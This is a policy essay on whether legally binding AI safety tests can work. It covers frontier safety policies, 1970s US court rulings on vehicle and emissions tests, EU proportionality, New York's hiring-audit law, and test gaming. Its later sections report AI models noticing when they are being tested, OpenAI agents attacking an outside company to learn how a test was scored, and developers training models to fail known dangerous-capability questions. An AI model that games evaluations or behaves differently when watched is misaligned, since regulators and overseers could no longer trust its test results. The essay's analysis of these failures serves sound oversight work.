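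An earlier complaint suggests that the erosion started before 2026. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define both the next thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations" for them before training models at ASL-3. The later policy included the thresholds but not the evaluations. This fits the critics' view that commitments give way when they become inconvenient, but it is equally consistent with the company finding the tests harder to design than it had expected.

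In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, take a middle position. They note that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise nobody would keep, and they think the Risk Reports add useful information about models used only internally. Their main worries are that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

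Even if perfect tests had shown a high risk, Anthropic would, on its own reasoning, still have been unwilling to pause alone. Better tests might have strengthened its case for industry-wide action, but they wouldn't have led it to keep its unilateral promise. The rewrite is therefore weaker evidence against legal thresholds than it first appears, because a law would also bind the competitors within its reach. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

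A law would not remove the ambiguity. A regulator looking at Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 would have had the same conflicting results and small trial. It would also have faced a problem that competition didn't cause, because some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later levels may be out of reach for any single company. The announcement cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A statute that made such protection a condition of release would in effect ban the models it covered, and put heavy pressure on whoever had to decide whether a model was covered.

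### Acting on doubt or acting on proof

OpenAI also classifies models as a precaution. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity on that basis, according to the model's system card. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher "Critical" level, and that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was at that level.

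OpenAI's doubt about hacking lasted less than a month, while Anthropic's doubt about biology had lasted more than nine. Much of the difference is probably because hacking tests come much closer to the real task than biology tests do. A precautionary rule is easier to accept where better evidence arrives soon, but in biology a "provisional" classification may turn out to be permanent.

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill require the government to establish that a model is dangerous before stopping it. Under the companies' rule, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards because nobody could show that it was safe. Since nobody could show that it was dangerous either, the same evidence would probably not have supported an order against it under either bill.

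Filters do far less harm than a ban if the doubt proves misplaced, so a law could use both approaches, placing the burden on the developer for safeguards and on the government for an outright halt. The emergency powers in these bills cover only the halt, so the developer's ordinary duties would have to cover the safeguards.

### When a required test is worth its burden

European law has a general principle for this kind of balance, called proportionality. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is about how much evaluation the EU can justify demanding from developers. Any EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim and is at least minimally effective, necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly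 outweigh its benefit.

These conditions can rule out some requirements before anyone agrees on a pass mark. For example, Claude Opus 4 answered the virology questions better than the average expert, but so had the previous model. A regulator that relied on those questions alone to rank the danger of new models would learn very little, so a duty to use them that way might not be suitable.

The 59-run rule requires 59 runs without a success, so testers can stop at the first success. For a model with a true success rate of 30%, that would take between three and four runs on average. A law that required all 59 runs every time would add expense without changing any decision under the rule. Stopping early would be a less restrictive way to get the same protection, which raises the question of whether requiring all 59 is necessary.

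Balance is the hardest condition to apply because it requires comparing the cost of a test with the value of what it might reveal. The hypothetical hospital study needed about 550 people in each group to narrow its margin to five points. Whether that is excessive depends on how much damage an AI-assisted attack would do, how likely the study is to change the decision, and whether a cheaper test would be as likely to change it. A large trial is easier to justify for a model that scores near the limit than for one that fails every simple task.

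Mougán and colleagues point out that there is no established method for making this comparison. EU law gives regulators some discretion where a case calls for a complex assessment of evidence. Without a method, regulators have to rely more on their own values, and they could protect the public too little or burden developers too much. The article treats this as a research problem and calls for scientific ways to match the amount of evaluation to its purpose, which could help a regulator judge when another hundred runs are worth paying for.

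## Would a test requirement survive in court?

Opponents of binding tests predict lawsuits, and American history supports that prediction. In the 1970s carmakers, truck builders and cement companies all challenged tests in court, and each time the judges found fault with the tests. But the faults were specific, and the agencies could have fixed most of them before issuing the rules.

### The crash-test dummy

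In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then wrote Standard 208, which required cars built after August 1975 to protect passengers who took no action themselves, which in practice meant airbags. To check a car, testers would drive it into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour and measure the forces on dummies in the seats.

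Chrysler, Ford, two other carmakers and an association of importers sued over an NHTSA standard. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit rejected most of their arguments. The companies said the government couldn't demand technology that wasn't ready, and the judges replied that pushing them to develop it was the purpose of the Act. The companies also complained that NHTSA kept changing the standard, in a series that reached 24 notices, but the judges saw nothing wrong with that, especially since the companies had asked for most of the changes.

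The carmakers won because the test was not "objective". The court held that an objective test must follow a rational procedure, rely on instrument readings instead of opinions, and give identical results when testers exactly duplicate the conditions. NHTSA had taken its description of the dummy from a Society of Automotive Engineers document. The neck could be stiff or flexible, and the chest and head could vary enough to change the readings. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that fit the description, crash identical cars and disagree about whether the car passed. The society's committee had described the document as a specification for a research tool that "can only be used as a guide".

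NHTSA promised to provide a better specification later, and not to penalise a company if the dummies explained why its test results differed from the government's. The court called the second promise "illusory", because officials would have to judge whether the dummies were to blame. It held that the government could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. The judges struck out the paragraph on the dummy, kept the parts of the standard that didn't depend on it, and postponed the airbag deadline until a reasonable time after NHTSA specified a proper dummy.

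The agency therefore lost on reproducibility. The carmakers also argued that the dummy predicted human injury poorly, which is an objection to validity, but the judges said they didn't need to decide that. The distinction is less clear in a later ruling, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, which describes the dummies as having failed to replicate several characteristics of the human body.

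Judge Miller, who dissented in part, thought "objective" should simply mean "measurable". He pointed out that the majority's definition would invalidate even a rule that an inspector can check by eye, such as one requiring a dummy's arm to stay inside the car as it rolls over. He also warned that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives.

NHTSA fixed the dummy quickly, publishing a detailed specification in 1973, with drawings and calibration tests, based on a dummy that General Motors had developed. But such a specification needs continual maintenance. In January 2025, NHTSA was still correcting the chest jacket and spine box of a later model in its rule *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference*.

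Airbags took much longer. Congress intervened, successive administrations changed their minds, and the law did not require airbags in all new cars until the 1998 model year. The ruling on the dummy explains only part of that delay.

### Brakes, exhausts and cement dust

Six years after the dummy ruling, another appeals court used the same definition of "objective" and reached a different result. In the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), truck builders and operators challenged a rule requiring heavy trucks to stop from 60 miles per hour within a set distance. NHTSA would test the trucks on tracks with a specified friction, or "skid number", of 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. The truck companies argued that a track's friction changes over time and with use.

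The judges held that the test was objective, since the same friction would produce the same result, but not practicable. A company could be sure of passing the government's test only by testing its own trucks on a more slippery road than the rule described. NHTSA said it allowed for this by using a stickier track, with a skid number of 85. The judges answered that companies were entitled to criteria they could rely on, not just informal assurances. The skid numbers also assumed a tyre that was no longer made, and the original formula contained a mathematical error.

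The court struck down the 60-mile-per-hour stopping distances for a separate reason. Meeting them required stronger front brakes and an antilock device, and a truck with those brakes could become unstable if the device failed. One haulage company found that 65% of the devices on the trailers it checked malfunctioned. NHTSA had tested three of the new tractor-trailers. The judges held that an agency must establish, with reasonable probability, that its rule doesn't make the roads more dangerous. The rest of the brake standard survived, as Levin (1978) of NHTSA explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to a trailer maker.

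One part of the ruling helps anyone defending an AI test. The judges accepted, based on common sense and studies of truck crashes, that trucks needed better brakes, without direct evidence that shorter stopping distances would prevent any particular number of accidents. A regulator who can't say how many attacks a given score would lead to might rely on similar reasoning.

Predictions got a harder reception. The Clean Air Act set strict limits on the exhaust of 1975 cars and let companies apply for a one-year suspension if the technology wasn't available. No car had yet driven 50,000 miles and met the limits, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to suspend them because it predicted that cars would. The D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) sets out the formula:

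$$\text{emissions at 50,000 miles} = \text{emissions at 4,000 miles} \times \text{deterioration factor}.$$

For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, EPA used a factor of 0.80, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a hypothetical car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor would predict 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, and the Academy's would predict 0.75. The legal limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor alone would determine whether the car passed.

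EPA's prediction rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car, and it came with no estimate of error. The judges accepted that an agency may predict, but required it to show that its method was reliable. They also compared the harm from each possible mistake. A needless one-year delay would do modest environmental damage, while wrongly refusing the delay could disrupt a huge industry, so the judges held the doubts against EPA. For an AI model that might help someone cause mass casualties, the same comparison could favour the regulator.

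Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result, but wrote that he didn't know enough about the engineering to say whether EPA's statistics were sound. He would instead have required the agency to let critics challenge its methods before it decided. The Supreme Court ruled out most of that approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which stops courts from imposing procedures that Congress hasn't required.

In another 1973 case, the same court examined EPA's limit on dust from new cement plants. EPA had tested two plants but released the details only after issuing the rule. An engineer working for a cement company then recalculated one result as about 0.40 pounds of dust per ton of raw material, above the limit of 0.30. EPA had reported that result as 0.20, and it didn't respond to his analysis.

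The cement makers also attacked a rule that smoke must be no more than 10% opaque, as judged by trained observers. In a government trial, six inspectors rated a plume known to have zero opacity. All six rated it above zero, and three rated it above 20%. The judges sent the matter back and told EPA to respond, because an agency shouldn't base a rule on data that only it has seen. They didn't decide who was right about either measurement.

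### How judges review an agency today

The strictest requirement in these cases, that a test produce identical results, came from the word "objective" in the 1966 Act. Congress could leave that word out of an AI statute. A court would then review an agency's test mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case on that standard, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), is also about airbags. NHTSA had repealed the requirement for automatic protection, and insurers sued. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its choice, and that it had failed to consider simply requiring airbags. An AI regulator would face the same scrutiny for weakening a test as for imposing one. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric* (1983), however, the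 Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. AI evaluation would probably receive that deference if the agency admits what it doesn't know.

Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means. For forty years, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges must now decide the meaning themselves. If an Act barred the release of models with "dangerous cyber capability" and the agency decided that finding software flaws counts, a judge would not have to accept that reading. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. *Loper Bright* also did not change how judges review an agency's findings of fact, and whether a mock network is a good stand-in for a real one is mostly a question of fact.

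An agency that relied on an old, general statute to block the release of models that fail a test would be in a much weaker position. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance.

### Who wrote the test

If Congress puts a test and a passing score directly into a statute, a developer can't challenge them as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, because that law governs agencies. The developer would need a constitutional argument, for example that the wording is too vague to follow or that the law restricts speech. A crude test is therefore hardest to challenge in court when it is written into a statute, but it is also hardest to correct there. State laws face additional objections, including that federal law overrides them or that they regulate commerce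 in other states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

A developer can challenge an agency's rule on any of the grounds raised in the 1970s cases, arguing that the agency misread the statute, ignored a serious comment, hid its data or failed to explain its number.

Borrowing a test from a standards body adds another risk, as it did with the dummy. A regulator who turned one of the US government's voluntary guides to AI evaluation into a binding rule would have to specify whatever the guide leaves to the reader's judgement. Federal rules also adopt a fixed edition of an outside document, and the agency has to amend its rule to adopt a new one. If a benchmark guide were updated frequently, the rule would soon require an outdated edition.

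The obvious objection to private auditors is that the government has handed its power to a private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme run by a private company because the company advised and the Federal Communications Commission made the decisions. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would probably survive the same objection, since they recommend corrections and only an official can suspend a model. The objection would be much stronger if a verifier's finding could block a release by itself. A developer that disagreed with a verifier would probably have to wait for the government to act on the report, and then sue the government.

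### Disclosure duties and free speech

A duty to publish test results avoids most of these arguments but raises a First Amendment one, because the amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more lenient toward rules that make businesses disclose facts. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can generally require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the duty isn't too burdensome.

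A law is harder to defend in court when it requires companies to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the same year, it blocked a duty to assess and reduce the risk that online services would expose children to harmful content. A developer could object to having to publish a judgement such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", as opposed to a fact such as "the model completed the attack in six of ten runs". Laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk, require some of both. Their defenders can answer that a weapons risk is a property of the product, while a definition of hate speech is a political position.

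An AI disclosure law is already being challenged in court. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

Developers could also make the opposite complaint, that a release gate prevents speech. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer that publishes its model's weights might claim the same protection. The analogy is imperfect because people don't read weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code.

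### A challenge in the European Union

In the EU, a dispute would probably begin with a request for access under Article 92 of the AI Act. The European Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn of the possible fine. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

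The developer would normally have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Filing wouldn't suspend the demand. To keep testers out in the meantime, the developer would have to persuade the court that the matter was urgent and its case plausible. The judges might first have to decide whether the developer can challenge a request for access as a binding act or must wait until it is fined.

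The developer could argue that the Commission lacked grounds for the evaluation, gave inadequate reasons, or made a disproportionate demand, for instance because documents the developer had already supplied answered the question. EU judges allow the Commission discretion in complex technical assessments, but they check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. They have full power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Either side could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

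A measurement method can fail in court because it was adopted in the wrong kind of legal act. Meta and TikTok challenged the supervision fees they pay under the Digital Services Act, which depend on how many users they have. In 2025, the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions instead of in a general legal act. It left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. A developer that never signed the voluntary Code of Practice could make a similar complaint if the Commission treated the Code's methods as compulsory.

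### An attack range with a line at one half

Suppose an American agency prohibits the release of any model that completes an attack range (a simulated network that the model tries to break into) in half of its runs. Suppose too that the statute, like the 1966 Act, requires tests to be objective and practicable.

The developer's best objection is that the rule doesn't fix the number of runs, the harness, the spending limit or what happens when the model cheats, so two laboratories could follow it faithfully and disagree about the same model. The same objection defeated the crash-test dummy specification. The agency would probably lose, even if it promised to be reasonable about disputed results.

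The agency could specify all of that and still have trouble meeting the demand for identical results, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Its best reply is that the legal measurement is a count over a fixed number of runs, with a margin of error stated in advance. No court in these cases had to consider a test with inherently random variation in its results, so a judge who took the Sixth Circuit's definition literally might reject this argument.

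The truck case adds a problem that clearer wording can't solve. With ten runs, a model fails the test if it succeeds five or more times. A developer that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a true success rate $p$ low enough that

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k} \le 0.05,$$

which means $p$ of about 22% or less. The rule appears to allow anything below 50%, but the developer has to overcompensate, just as the truck builders did with their slippery roads. With a hundred runs, it could aim for about 41%. The number of runs is therefore part of the legal argument about practicability as well as a matter of statistics.

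Other objections would have mixed success:

| Objection | Likely result | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| The range doesn't resemble a defended network | Fails if the agency explains its choice and answers its critics | Estimate how far results on the range could mislead |
| Nothing supports one half over 40% | Succeeds if the agency gives no reason; courts rarely replace a number that an agency has explained | Explain how it weighed wrongly blocking a model against wrongly releasing one |
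| The developer can't examine the range | Strong, because the agency would be relying on data that only it has seen | Publish the method and let the developer's experts inspect the range in confidence |
| The range runs software that nobody uses now | Strong, like the discontinued tyre | Set dates for updating it |
| No known safeguard would get the model under the line | Weak, since Congress can force companies to develop technology | Allow more time |
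| The rule censors the developer | Uncertain, and most plausible for published weights | Limit the rule to specific dangerous abilities and provide quick access to a judge |

If Congress wrote the same sentence into a statute, most of the table would no longer apply. The developer could still argue that the requirement is censorship, and that a rule about "half of its runs" is too vague when nobody has said how many runs there are.

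### When a lawsuit improves the test

The cement case is the best evidence that a lawsuit can improve a measurement, because the companies' objections forced EPA to collect evidence it should have had at the start. After the 1973 ruling, EPA tested five more plants, and all seven results showed that companies could meet the dust limit. It also ran further trials with trained smoke observers and kept the 10% opacity limit, but allowed 20% in some extreme circumstances. The industry sued again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the standards in *Portland Cement Association v. Russell E. Train* (1975).

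That took about two years, which was tolerable because a cement kiln lasts for decades and the court hadn't cancelled the limit in the meantime. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in two years. If a court suspended a release gate while the agency improved its test, the models that prompted the rule could be on sale, or obsolete, before the new test was ready. The delay was even longer in the truck case, where NHTSA didn't require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until the late 1990s.

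Legislators can shorten these delays. They could set deadlines for court review, tell judges to send a faulty test back without cancelling it unless the fault is serious, and let the agency keep enforcing a duty to test and report while judges consider the pass mark. They could also require the agency to publish its protocol and trial results before the rule takes effect, so that critics like the cement company's engineer can find mistakes early.

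Lawsuits are much better at exposing tests that are too harsh than tests that are too lenient. A developer whose dangerous model passes has no reason to sue. Others can, as insurers did over airbags, but they must show that the rule harms them, and they need evidence that the test misses something. The insurers had decades of crash records, whereas most of the comparable evidence about frontier models belongs to their developers.

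## Do required tests get gamed or reduced to paperwork?

A court can check whether an agency specified its test properly, but not whether companies will take the test honestly once their income depends on the result. Opponents of mandates expect that many won't, and cite the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure loses its value once people have a reason to do well on it.

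Required tests can go wrong in three ways. A company can do exactly what the law says and still tell the public nothing useful. It can raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It can also pressure the people who decide what the result means.

### New York's bias audits

The best-documented case of the first failure is Local Law 144, a New York City law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, employers may not use such software without a bias audit and notices to candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

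The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of a group that the software selects}}{\text{share of the most selected group}}.$$

If the software advances 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

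Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the employers had no New York job open at the time. Of the 267 that did, only 14 had posted an audit.

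Nobody could say how many of the employers with no audit online were breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its result alone, gives that result more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its use qualifies, so two companies using the same program can reach opposite answers. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have paid for an audit and withheld it. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

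The audits that employers did publish were often uninformative. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them from 44 reports. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors used randomly generated scores for made-up applicants. Such an audit tends to find little bias because random numbers don't depend on race or sex. Several employers also appeared to have posted the same results, which the rules may permit because employers that use the same tool can pool their data.

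Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the software selects 50% of men and 400 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.8, and that another 500 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 500 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the software rejected them all (400 of 1,500 women selected) and 1.2 if it selected them all (900 of 1,500). Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that, in the worst case for each group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

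### A loophole, a weak metric or weak enforcement

Critics disagree about what went wrong. *Null Compliance* mainly blames the loophole. Of the 26 employers that answered its researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor and author of a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM, the human resources association, that the law is "absolutely toothless" because employers have so much discretion. Gerchick and colleagues put more weight on the audits, since many of the problems they found didn't break the rules.

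The New York State Comptroller, whose office checks the work of public agencies, blamed enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the comptroller's December 2025 review, which covered the law's first two years. The city agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency.

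Each of the three explanations has some support, but they account for different problems. The loophole best explains why so few audits exist, though nobody can prove this without knowing who uses the software. The rules on data explain why many of the published audits contain so little information, and stricter enforcement of the same rules could not have fixed that. Weak enforcement explains why the agency missed faults that another public body found in the same documents.

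The lack of a minimum ratio may also have discouraged publication. An employer that posts a low ratio obeys the city law but gives federal officials and private lawyers evidence of discrimination. *Null Compliance* reports that some clients of auditors in a companion study paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In its sample, only 9 of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were hiding bad results. But in the larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers and software vendors did publish unflattering figures.

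The law may still have changed some behaviour, since one employer said it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. Enforcement may also be improving. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. By November 2026 the agency had a larger budget and more staff, and algorithmic decisions were among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

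Frontier developers would find it harder to use the New York loophole, because the proposed laws use computation, revenue or spending to decide which companies they cover, and officials can check these. The FRONTIER Act's rule that developers set their own risk thresholds is a closer parallel, since a developer could choose a threshold that no model will ever reach.

### Cars that recognised the test

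Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though the science behind them was mature. American regulators had tested car exhaust in laboratories since the 1970s. They ran each car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds, and different laboratories could repeat the procedure.

Because the official emissions test was precisely specified, Volkswagen's software could recognize it from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and reduced them in ordinary driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software.

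The laboratory readings were accurate, but for years they did not expose Volkswagen's cheating. The first of these cars went on sale in the United States as 2009 models. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while a BMW mostly met it. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that barely helped. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels. Required approval had not prevented years of deception, but it gave regulators the leverage to end it.

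The detail that the Sixth Circuit demanded of the crash-test dummy also makes a test easier to recognise, which is a problem for anyone designing a test that can survive in court. From 2017, European regulators responded to the scandal by adding tests on real roads, where traffic, weather and hills vary. They accepted less repeatable results and at first allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

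AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they might behave better under test, as the Volkswagens did, without anyone programming them to. A regulator who found such a difference would then have to work out whether the developer had intended it.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers can also raise their models' scores by training on the test, deliberately or by accident. Models learn from text collected from the internet, which can include published tests. In the clearest recent example, OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that every model it checked had memorised some of the material. In 2025 the MathArena project, which tests models on maths competition problems soon after they become public, found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from the 2024 edition of an American school competition.

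Suspicions that companies game tests are easier to find than proof. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, says that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies could be training on it. Such scores could also come from better models.

A developer can also submit a different version of a model from the one it releases. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and had not released it. The released version later ranked 32nd.

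In all these examples, the developer benefited from a high score. Under a law against dangerous abilities, the developer would want a low score, and a model that had already seen leaked questions would look more dangerous. A developer determined to cheat would therefore train its model to fail the known questions. In the invented hospital study, it could make the model useless on the mock network's particular software without changing its help with other networks. Safeguard tests are easier to cheat on because a model can learn to refuse the exact requests on the list, like the talking toy that refused whenever it heard "help".

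A regulator can look for this by adding new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses 98 of 100 published dangerous requests but only 85 of 100 new ones. The gap is 13 points, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{100}+\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.038.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model had refused 95 of the new requests, the interval would include zero and the regulator would need a longer list. The method also works only if the two lists are equally hard, which someone has to establish before the test.

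### Judging one's own model

A company may not need to cheat on a test if it also interprets the result. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, was unusually direct about what this was like under the old version. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either of two higher thresholds, one for more serious weapons risks and one for automated AI research, the policy would have required safeguards that he thought the company couldn't build in time. In practice, the company would have had to pause, which he expected to do it great damage and the public little good while competitors carried on.

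Karnofsky wrote that he saw "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

He was in a position to know because he advised the executive responsible for the policy, and the admission doesn't flatter his employer. But he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year and cited the pressure as one reason for it. Outsiders can't check whether any particular judgement would have been different without that pressure, and no other developer has published a similar account.

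Karnofsky also worried that the policy's written standard had skewed Anthropic's security work, though nobody was cheating. Staff put much of their security effort into a few measures that seemed especially promising for meeting the standard, such as limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, to make it harder to steal a model's weights. He thinks this may have come at the expense of many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

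His solution was to reduce the penalty for an unwelcome finding. The new Risk Reports describe how high the risk is without requiring a pause, and he expects this to make them more honest. A legislature could instead keep the penalty and have an official, rather than the company, make the judgement. That would remove the conflict of interest inside the company, but an official whose finding could cost a major employer billions of dollars would also come under pressure.

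### Models that pursue the score

AI systems can also try to get around the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

The usual remedies for gaming assume that the cheater is a person or company that fears punishment. But an AI model can itself cheat on a test, so a developer could follow every rule and still submit a false score. The regulator therefore needs records of what the model did as well as the final score. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to tell when someone is testing them.

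Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so a law that requires tests for hacking ability also has to require secure places to run them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should take place during training, because a misaligned model could do damage before its release. A test required only at release would come too late to prevent that damage.

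### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is to keep test questions secret. This works against accidental leaks but is expensive in cybersecurity, where the best questions use software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with thirty of them could cost up to $3 million to build. The questions may also stay secret for only one test, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record what the testers ask.

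Tests also have to be kept secret from developers. Epoch AI kept most of its FrontierMath problems from the public, but it acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and there is no evidence that it broke the agreement. A legal test would need a firmer arrangement than a verbal promise. To withstand a court challenge, it would also have to let the developer's experts inspect the method in confidence.

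Outside evaluators can help only if they have enough access and independence. Some testers told Axios they now get days rather than weeks with a model before release, often through a connection that limits how many questions they can ask. Chan attributes this to the voluntary system, in which testers "have to stay on their good side" to keep getting access from developers. A legal right of access would mean testers no longer depended on developers' goodwill for that access.

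The strongest evidence on how dependence on fees affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists, which *Null Compliance* cites on false reporting. Factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

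Anthropic's proposal for a common fund and random assignment of auditors resembles the Gujarat reform. The FRONTIER Act doesn't go as far, because it bans paying some auditors by result but still lets developers choose whom to hire. Before the Gujarat reform, auditors had a reason to report good results even without a bonus, because the firms they audited would choose the next year's auditor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose further protections in *Frontier AI Auditing*, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They would also create a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, but they are frank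 about the limits of present methods. They define four levels of assurance and regard the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

The comptroller's review suggests that this kind of second inspection can be worthwhile. It needed no new science, but it did need a body with the authority and staff to reread the published audits. Keeping old audits would help too. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so they recommend that companies send every audit to a public archive.

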